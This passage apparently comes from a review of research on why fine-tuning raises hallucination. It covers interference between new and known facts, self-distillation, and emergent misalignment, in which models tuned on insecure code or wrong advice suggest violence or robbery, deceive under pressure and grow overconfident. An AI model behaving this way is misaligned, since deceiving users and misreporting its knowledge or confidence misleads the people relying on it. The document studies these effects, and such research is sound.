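| Highly known | 93 | 80 | 95 |
| Maybe known | 64 | 43 | 60 |
| Weakly known | 15–17 | 14 | 4–5 |

Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell 21 points, more than on highly known ones. By contrast, training on known facts alone cut accuracy on weakly known facts by more than two thirds, while adding unknown facts mostly preserved it. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes the model worse at retrieving harder ones.

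### Invented cities and random identifiers

So far, these results fit learned guessing as well as interference. To distinguish these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues varied what the new names looked like. They argue that if the model is learning to guess, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever the names. If it is running out of capacity, damage should grow with the number of new facts, also regardless of the names. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, damage should depend mostly on how closely the new names resemble old ones.

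Each new fact paired an invented place with a real country. Some training sets used names made by recombining tokens from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in. The training sets contained between 1,000 and a million new facts, and the model learned all of them in every case.

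Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with identifiers at every size. The kind of answer made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and by 4 points with a million identifiers.

They also built intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal vectors for these names resembled those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

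| New place names | Similarity to real cities before tuning | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal vectors for held-out real places drifted during training, using one minus the cosine similarity to the original vector. The drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch whichever names they used, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there with identifiers but climbed to about 11% with name-like places. The real places also moved relative to one another.

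The 39-point loss is unlikely to come from a lack of storage capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which gives this model at least 3 billion bits. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts need roughly 8 million bits, or less than 0.3% of the total. For the same reason, the small losses with identifiers are weak evidence about much larger fine-tunes. Marek and colleagues show that capacity can run out. After they trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens of English and Spanish text per parameter, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

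### A memory of keys and answers

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has an answer vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact,

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top,$$

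where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the model computes a score for each candidate,

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x,$$

and returns the answer with the highest score. For Milan, the score for Italy comes mainly from Milan's own entry. But other cities have keys that partly point the same way as Milan's, so their entries contribute as well.

Now suppose fine-tuning adds the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The loss is $-\log p_{\text{Greece}}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model currently gives to answer $y$ for Bergadena. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is $p_y$, minus 1 if $y$ is Greece. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the memory by

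$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y.$$

The step adds Greece to the entry for Bergadena and subtracts $\bar u$, the average of the answers the model currently expects. Its effect on Milan's score for any answer $y$ is

$$u_y^\top\,\Delta W\,k_{\text{Milan}} = \underbrace{\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle}_{\text{answer term}} \times \underbrace{\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle}_{\text{key overlap}}.$$

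The answer term sets which answers rise or fall and by how much. The key overlap sets how strongly the change reaches Milan.

Made-up numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose all answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the model initially gives Greece and Italy 1% each for Bergadena. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a key overlap of 0.7, one step raises Greece's score for Milan by $0.1 \times 0.99 \times 0.7$ and lowers Italy's by $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.7$, so Greece gains 0.07 on Italy. If Italy was ahead by 1, fifteen such steps would make the model place Milan in Greece, compared with two hundred at an overlap of 0.05.

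A real fine-tune adds many facts with different answers, and their effects on Milan partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues split the total into a systematic part, which fades as the model learns the new facts, and a random part. The random part arises because answer vectors aren't exactly at right angles, and it grows with the sum of the squared overlaps,

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2,$$

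where $h$ is the old subject and $j$ runs over the $M$ new ones. The resulting forgetting law is

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right).$$

Here $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer led its closest alternative before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin. This would explain why maybe-known facts, which presumably have smaller margins, lost more than highly known ones.

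The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, although the drift measurements show that they move. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer and that none has the old fact's answer, whereas in the experiments thousands of invented places share the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the law only to predict which condition causes more forgetting.

Even some of those predictions fail if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ is at least 202,500. For 10,000 name-like places it can't exceed 10,000, because no squared similarity is greater than 1. The law therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the 10,000 name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. Some of the measured similarity must therefore cause little forgetting,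 perhaps because it comes from a component shared by all subjects' keys. Pushes towards different countries through that component would move every old fact in the same way, and they would largely cancel because these training sets represented the countries evenly.

### Lost facts that the model still holds

A shared component does cause trouble when the new answers are alike. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, drawing the first group's attributes from one half of the possible answers and the second group's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes all came from the second group's half.

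Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model never saw the first group again during fine-tuning, so the facts that came back must have survived in its weights. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a similar memory of keys and answers. Because all keys share a component, every new fact moves all the old ones in the same direction. If the new answers lie in one region, these movements add up and push the old facts towards it. The shift later also hinders the new facts, because a normalization layer, which rescales the model's internal vectors to a fixed length, shrinks the part that identifies each person as the common part grows. Once the model has learned who the new people are, training reduces the shift, and the old facts reappear. But smaller changes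 specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared.

They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Old facts recovered after training on invented people with randomly chosen attributes, but not after training on real products and their makers. In the product data, the kind of product hints at the kind of company, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix brought most of the old facts back, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

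Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that many such drops in accuracy happen because the model becomes less able to apply its knowledge to a task. The losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured look more like the slow, lasting kind. The answers in their study were spread over many countries, and the old places moved relative to one another. But Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether the missing facts could be recovered, and they note that some may still be in the weights.

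### Limiting changes to the output

If learning a fact disturbs the answers to similar questions, a direct remedy is to penalise changes in the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as a teacher. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

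$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\bigr).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.

They compared this with methods that restrict the weights. The simplest methods pull the weights towards zero or towards an earlier version of the model. Elastic weight consolidation holds a weight more firmly the more it seems to matter for old knowledge.

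| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Pull towards zero (weight decay) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Pull towards earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |

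Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the unknown facts.

The associative-memory model suggests why the weight penalties do so little. The size of the Bergadena update is

$$\|\Delta W\| = \eta\,\|u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\|\,\|k_{\text{Bergadena}}\|,$$

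which doesn't contain Milan's key. An update of a given size may wreck Milan or leave it alone, and a penalty on size treats both cases the same. The KL penalty acts on the scores themselves, where the interference does its harm. It applies only to the training questions, so it protects Milan only to the extent that Milan's representation resembles theirs. In practice, this seems to be enough. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, self-distillation kept the drift of real places near 5%, the same level as with identifiers.

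The penalty also only needs to cover the likely tokens. In the same experiment, applying it to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

Marek and colleagues found that a KL penalty also reduces forgetting when the test questions are very different from the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested it on science and general-knowledge questions. Standard fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on these questions, but a KL penalty on text the model had generated before fine-tuning prevented almost all of the loss. Hardware code contains few names like those in general-knowledge questions, so a model can evidently forget facts about a name without being trained on a similar one.

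Where a fine-tune needs to teach only a format or a style, developers can stop the model from learning new facts. Training only the attention layers did this in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which learned 1% of the unknown facts but still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. Training only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of each block, caused as much forgetting as training everything. Kaplan and colleagues also trained various smaller parts of the network and found that held-out accuracy fell as the model learned more unknown facts, whichever part they trained. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, they add that limiting training to the attention block may not be enough and that it can be necessary to train only one of its matrices.

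The researchers also tested self-distillation and attention-only training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. On 229 held-out questions that the model had known firmly, standard fine-tuning first raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.9%, then lowered it to 79.5%. Final accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A judge model rated the base model's replies above reference answers for 38.8% of test instructions. This share rose to 50.5% with standard fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training.

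These results point the same way as the controlled ones, but the effects are small. The model got about six fewer questions right after standard fine-tuning than before it, and about 13 fewer than after self-distillation. The preference scores vary by one or two points between runs, so the difference between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation may be noise.

### Whether this rules out learned guessing

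Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main driver of these errors. Their strongest evidence against learned guessing is the experiment with identifiers, in which the model learned to give confident answers about a million places it had never encountered. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have formed in that experiment too, but the model could still locate real places almost as well as before, so guessing is a poor explanation for the loss of known facts.

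The experiment doesn't rule out one version of the guessing explanation, though. A model could learn to guess about names that look like cities but not about strings that look like database entries. The damage would then also grow with resemblance, as it did in the graded test. But the model had answered all the held-out questions correctly every time before tuning, so this version has to assume that a habit of guessing can displace a firm memory, an assumption the interference explanation doesn't need.

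Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". This removed both the encouragement to guess and the new facts that the model would have had to store, so their relabelling experiment doesn't settle the dispute either.

Kaplan and colleagues used only held-out questions whose answers the model firmly knew, and counted an error only where it had previously been right. Their results therefore also don't show what happens on questions the model never could answer. A model that used to decline questions about obscure people and now invents answers would show no change on this measure. Becker and colleagues did study such questions, and found that unfamiliar claims in the training replies almost eliminated refusals to write biographies. Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the model already knew little about most of these people.

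The two explanations may even describe one mechanism. In the associative-memory model, "I don't know" can be one more answer with a vector of its own. Suppose the model gives it a probability $p_{\text{IDK}}$ for a new subject $j$, and the training example supplies a definite answer instead. If the answer vectors are at right angles, the update changes the score for "I don't know" on another subject $h$ by

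$$-\eta\,p_{\text{IDK}}(j)\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

For subjects with similar keys, this change is always negative. Pushes towards Greece, Peru and Japan partly cancel, but pushes away from "I don't know" add up. Familiar training examples have almost no effect, because the model gives "I don't know" a probability near zero for them. So only training on unfamiliar facts would suppress refusals, which is the pattern Becker and colleagues found. The suppression should also be weaker for names that look different from those in training. To test this, researchers could take a model that declines questions about unfamiliar places, fine-tune one copy on places like Bergadena and another on random identifiers, and count how often each still declines.

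## The view that narrow training changes the model's general character

Learned guessing and interference both arise from training on facts that are new to the model. But a model can also start stating falsehoods after training on bad answers about subjects it already knows well. One explanation is that the bad answers change the kind of speaker the model imitates. Someone who gives careless or malicious advice about cars probably isn't reliable about history either, so a model that imitates such a speaker would state falsehoods on unrelated subjects too.

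### Harmful answers after training on code

The idea comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended violence as a quick way to make money, and some called for the eradication of humanity. A model trained on secure code didn't give such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment and attribute it to the intent or context that the training data implies.

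The effect looks more common on some questions than on others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Many of the questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, have no correct answer, so they can't show whether a model has become less accurate or less honest about facts.

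### Characters learned before fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong advice in place of insecure code. The advice covered health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

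GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on each set of wrong answers, but not after training on any of the correct sets. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues explain this by what the model learned before fine-tuning. Its original training text contains many kinds of speaker, including immoral ones, and the model learned to imitate them all. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the model's tendency to imitate speakers who would give such answers, because this lowers the loss. Those speakers also have other habits, which the model then imitates too.

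A simplified version of this argument treats the model as a weighted mixture of characters,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on character $k$ and $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this character gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If each training example shifts the weights towards the characters who make it more probable, as in Bayes' rule, the new weights are

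$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a careful character has a weight of 99.9% and gives bad advice 1% of the time, while a careless one has a weight of 0.1% and gives bad advice half the time. Each bad example multiplies the odds of the careless character by 50, so after two of them its weight is about 71%. Each good example roughly halves the odds, so in this made-up case the careless character becomes dominant only if more than about 15% of the examples are bad. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the advice, so the shift affects answers on other subjects too.

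Real training changes a network's weights in small steps and doesn't follow this rule exactly. But Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment depended on the share of bad examples. In datasets of 6,000 examples, training on health advice caused mild misalignment once 25% of the answers were wrong, compared with 75% for code.

The researchers looked for characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate components. Out of 2.1 million components, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened each one. Strengthening the most influential component made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it responds most to toxic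 speech by morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several of the other influential components relate to sarcasm.

The change was also easy to reverse. The model trained on insecure code almost stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on a little over a hundred examples of secure code. Training it instead on a similar number of correct health answers reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%. So few examples are unlikely to have restored much lost knowledge, which suggests that the original fine-tuning had mostly changed behaviour.

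However, the main score in this study counts malicious, illegal and unethical answers, not factual errors. Where Wang and colleagues examined factual errors, the results don't fit a single bad character. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a component related to sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The model trained on insecure code was also notably less likely to give incorrect answers than the models trained on wrong advice. If a change of character explains the spread of falsehoods, several characters must be involved, and the most malicious one may not be the least accurate.

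### What a change of character predicts

This view predicts that a model trained on bad answers will state falsehoods about unrelated subjects, even on questions it used to answer correctly. Learned guessing and interference do not predict this as directly, because both depend on facts that are new to the model. If the view is right, the quality of the training answers matters most, so a matched control trained on good answers should stay truthful.

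The view also predicts that the model's accuracy will fall while its stated confidence stays the same. A careless speaker doesn't notice errors and a dishonest one hides them, so neither has a reason to hedge more as the errors increase. The model would still have its knowledge but would misreport it, and it would seldom admit that it didn't know something.

### Falsehoods outside the tuned subject

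Domingues and colleagues tested the prediction about falsehoods with their benchmark EMERGE, published in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. Six contain wrong advice from the OpenAI study, and the others include insecure code, bad medical answers, wrong mathematics and flattery. The benchmark has 3,202 test prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including hallucination.

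The hallucination test has 400 factual questions, half from TruthfulQA and half from another general-knowledge set. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers removed questions on subjects covered in its fine-tuning data. Each model answered every remaining question ten times, and two other models judged the answers against a reference. The hallucination rate is the share of coherent, non-refusal answers that the judges scored below 30 out of 100.

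Models that already hallucinate often have less room to get worse, so the benchmark divides the increase by the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that every answer is false. If 30% of a model's answers are false at the start, a shift of 0.406 raises that to 30 + 0.406 × 70, or about 58%. Llama-3.3-70B had a shift of this size, but it started at 18%, so it ended at about 52%.

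The table shows the hallucination results averaged over the datasets. The last column adds the average rise to the starting rate, so it is approximate.

| Model | Shift | Hallucination rate before | Average rise (points) | Approximate rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 30.5% | 50.5 | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 18.1% | 33.4 | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 34.8% | 20.1 | 55% |
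| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 45.7% | 15.3 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.262 | 27.7% | 18.7 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.200 | 31.8% | 14.0 | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 23.5% | 0.2 | 24% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 22.7% | 0.1 | 23% |

For six of the eight models, narrow training on bad answers led to many more false answers on other subjects. The content of the answers seems responsible, because the average shift across models was 0.254 after training on bad answers and only 0.029 in the matched controls. The exact sizes are less certain, because each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and for the same six models the headline shift falls just below the paper's 95% interval for it. For Llama-3.3-70B, that interval runs from 0.435 to 0.463.

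The reassuring results for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B may mean only that the training had little effect on them. One of the 13 datasets consists of hallucinated answers. After training on it, Llama-3.3-70B had a hallucination shift of 0.974 on subjects that the dataset didn't cover, and Qwen3-32B had a shift of 0.930. The shift was 0.010 for Gemma-4-31B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. This check is rough because only 23 questions remained for it. Still, if training directly on hallucinations doesn't make a model hallucinate on new subjects, we wouldn't expect training on bad car advice to do so. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B changed little because most of its layers replace standard attention with an unusual design, which LoRA left unchanged.

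The eight kinds of bad behaviour mostly rose and fell together. After the researchers removed the average differences between datasets, a single common factor accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation. Hallucination followed the overall shift most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92. We would expect this pattern if the training changed the model's general character, but a broad decline in answer quality could produce a similar one. Coherence fell in every model, and in Qwen3-8B the share of coherent answers dropped by 26.5 points.

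### Whether lost knowledge or fewer refusals explain the rise

A model might also hallucinate more because it has forgotten facts. Domingues and colleagues checked for this with multiple-choice science questions, arithmetic word problems and an instruction-following test. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points on average across these tests, while its hallucination rate nearly tripled. Across all the fine-tunes, the change in ability correlated weakly with the hallucination shift (−0.27).

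Lost knowledge may matter more for Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest hallucination shift and the largest drop in general ability. Training on wrong legal advice lowered accuracy on the science questions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 0.2 for wrong car advice. The tests cover only a small part of a model's knowledge, so they could miss the loss of less common facts.

The hallucination rate leaves out refusals, so it could also rise if the model learned to guess at questions it used to decline. Domingues and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with scored answers both before and after fine-tuning. The ranking of the shifts stayed the same, with a correlation of 1.00, so learned guessing is unlikely to explain most of the rise. However, a correlation between rankings doesn't show whether the shifts became somewhat smaller.

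### Falsehoods without general misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein found that malice and falsehoods often don't appear together, although they usually should if one change of character caused both. They fine-tuned 12 open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They repeated most of the experiments with a second random seed.

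To measure general misalignment, they had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, and counted a run as affected when the model trained on insecure code did significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

Truthfulness got worse in 13 runs and general alignment in seven. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both. In eight runs, the model became less truthful without becoming measurably more malicious.

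This is evidence against a single bad character, but it is weaker than the numbers make it look. A run just below the significance threshold is classed as unaffected, even if it is nearly identical to one just above it. The two tests may also differ in how small a change they can detect. EMERGE measures the size of each shift and finds that the behaviours mostly move together. Both results could hold if the behaviours share a cause but truthfulness is easier to degrade.

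During training, the loss of truthfulness tended to follow the model's progress in writing insecure code, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with only 0.07 for the loss of general alignment. Even so, most models learned nearly all of the coding task before their truthfulness fell significantly. In 11 of the 13 affected runs, stopping earlier avoided a significant loss on TruthfulQA and kept an average of 99% of what the model had learned about the task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had completed 99.7% of the task by step 12 of about 40, with no significant loss of truthfulness. Stopping earlier didn't work for one run each of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B, where truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task.

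Early stopping may be less effective than this sounds. Schreiber and Goldstein treat a checkpoint as safe if the difference between the two models isn't statistically significant, so some loss may already have occurred. In two runs, the last such checkpoint came at step 40, almost at the end of training. Truthfulness in those runs had probably been falling gradually before the difference became significant.

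They also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test, perhaps because many of its items concern harm and safety, which are close to the training subject. Only seven became less truthful on TruthfulQA. Stopping training earlier prevented this in four of those seven while keeping at least 90% of the training progress.

How large the damage looks depends on which models are compared. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o, the untuned model scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA. It scored 63.5% after training on insecure code and 83.0% after training on secure code. Insecure code therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the other 7.5 points of the gap between the two tuned models come from the improvement after training on secure code.

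### Whether larger models are more affected

The two studies' findings on model size seem to conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o. After medical training, the correlation was 0.90 for general misalignment and 0.72 for the loss of truthfulness. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models shifted more on hallucination than the larger ones in the same families.

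The two studies covered different ranges of model size, though. The largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, while the correlation for insecure code comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion. Only a few of the tested models are that large, so the correlation could reflect their families or original training as much as their size.

Narrow training can also harm smaller models. In EMERGE, whose datasets are mostly wrong advice and other bad answers, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters hallucinated much more after fine-tuning. By contrast, no open model below 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both runs on insecure code. For a small model, the kind of bad data probably matters more than the exact size.

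### Lying and ignorance

If the model's character has changed but its knowledge hasn't, it should state falsehoods even where it has access to the truth. EMERGE tests this directly with deception questions from MASK, an honesty test whose prompts pressure a model to deny a fact. In half of the questions, the prompt supplies the fact, so the model can't be ignorant of it.

When the prompt contained the truth, training on bad answers led to an average deception shift of 0.400, nearly as large as the 0.451 shift when the model had to rely on its own knowledge. In the matched controls, overall deception fell slightly, with a shift of −0.114.

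Gemma-4-31B shows that deceiving under pressure and answering factual questions wrongly are different problems. Its deception shift after fine-tuning was 0.425, but it hallucinated no more than before. It already denied the truth in 70% of its answers before fine-tuning, so the shift represents a rise of only 12 points. The deception scores are also less reliable than the hallucination scores, because the two judges agreed less with human ratings of deception than with human ratings of hallucination.

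Another approach is to look for signs of the correct answer in a model that gives the wrong one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, they sorted the wrong answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd. For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answers ranged from Madrid to the Gulf of Mexico.

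The more wrong the training answers were, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions. With mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level of error to more than 60% at the most extreme. The model kept most of its general knowledge.

The researchers then gave the model new questions from the subjects it had been tuned on. When it wrote its own answers, they were about as wrong as the ones in its training data. But when it had to choose between the true answer and five wrong ones, it still gave the true answer the highest probability, so it hadn't lost the ability to recognise the truth. This doesn't show that all of its knowledge was intact, because multiple-choice questions look unlike the training examples, and the training may not have affected how the model answers them. By a separate measure based on the model's internal activity, true and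 false answers had become harder to tell apart.

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on one false claim at a time, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. They used 12 claims and produced the training answers in two ways. In one, they told the model that wrote the answers to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, they gave it a description of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before training.

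Both kinds of training taught the model to state the false fact, but training based on the description of a consistent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment was highest where the model's internal activity still favoured the true fact after training. For the answers written under instructions to state a falsehood, the correlation between the two across facts was 0.96, leaving out one exception. This fits the idea of a change in character, because a model that states a false fact while still representing the truth is behaving more like a liar than like a model that has adopted the false fact and is mistaken.

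The evidence from the graded wrong answers is less clear, because absurd and plausible answers differ in more than how strongly the model rejects them. It also seems to conflict with the OpenAI study, where subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned.

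These findings may not apply to training on true facts that a model has never encountered. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded facts that the untuned model didn't clearly believe, because the training would have had no belief to contradict. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on a dataset like the invented-authors dataset would change a model's character.

There is also some evidence that researchers can reverse the dishonesty without teaching the model anything. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had a model give honest and dishonest answers to questions about mistakes it had supposedly made, and used the difference in its internal activity to find a direction associated with honesty. They report that pushing an emergently misaligned model's activity in this direction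 restored its honesty. Steering couldn't have supplied facts that the model lacked. However, the prompts used to find the direction already described the mistakes, so the direction may have more to do with disclosing information than with recalling it.

### The missing measurement of confidence

The character view predicts that falsehoods will spread and that the model will sound as sure as before. These experiments support the first prediction but don't test the second. Domingues and colleagues, like Schreiber and Goldstein, score whether answers are false or harmful but don't ask models how confident they are. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measure probabilities on multiple-choice questions rather than stated confidence, and only within the tuned subjects.

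The answer would matter a lot in practice. Suppose the model whose hallucination rate rises from 30% to 58% stated 80% confidence in every answer before fine-tuning, and that every answer it doesn't hallucinate is correct.

| Case | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70% | 80% | 10 | 0.22 |
| After, confidence unchanged | 42% | 80% | 38 | 0.39 |
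| After, confidence falls with accuracy | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0.24 |

After fine-tuning, the model states the same number of falsehoods whether its confidence falls with its accuracy or stays at 80%. But the fall in confidence at least warns users that its answers have become unreliable, and they get no such warning if it stays at 80%.

The closest evidence comes from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who used 50 neutral questions to measure how far fine-tuning moved Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity along directions associated with eight character traits. Overconfidence, dishonesty and machiavellianism rose most, and overconfidence rose further when the training answers were more wrong. A lack of hedging in the training examples can't explain this, because the researchers had forbidden hedges in both the correct and the wrong answers. But these shifts don't show how sure the model would say it was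 if a user asked, or whether it would still be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

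## The view that ordinary fine-tuning inflates confidence

The explanations so far all depend on something unusual in the training data, such as facts the model doesn't know or answers that are wrong. Another view is that training on correct, familiar answers is enough to make a model overconfident, because the loss keeps falling as the model assigns those answers higher probabilities, even after it gets them right. The model would lose no knowledge, but its confidence would no longer match how often it is right. Most of the evidence concerns token probabilities rather than the confidence that models state.

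### Why confidence keeps rising

The loss on a training example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the training answer. On a question with four options, the model answers correctly once the right option is the most probable, which can happen at just over 25%. Raising the probability further can't improve accuracy on that question, but it still lowers the loss, from 0.51 at 60% to 0.01 at 99%. The loss reaches zero only at 100%.

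The same loss would discourage overconfidence if the model still got some training questions wrong. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability $c$ on every question, spreads the rest evenly over the other three options, and is right on a share $a$ of the questions. Its average loss is

$$L(c) = -a\log c - (1-a)\log\frac{1-c}{3}.$$

The derivative is zero at $c = a$, so the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. But training uses only the loss on the training questions. Once the model gets all of those right, $a$ is 1 and the loss is lowest at 100% confidence. The table shows what happens if the model's confidence rises equally on new questions, of which it gets 80% right.

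| Confidence | Loss on training questions (all right) | Loss on new questions (80% right) | Gap on new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.81 | 20 (too low) |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0 |
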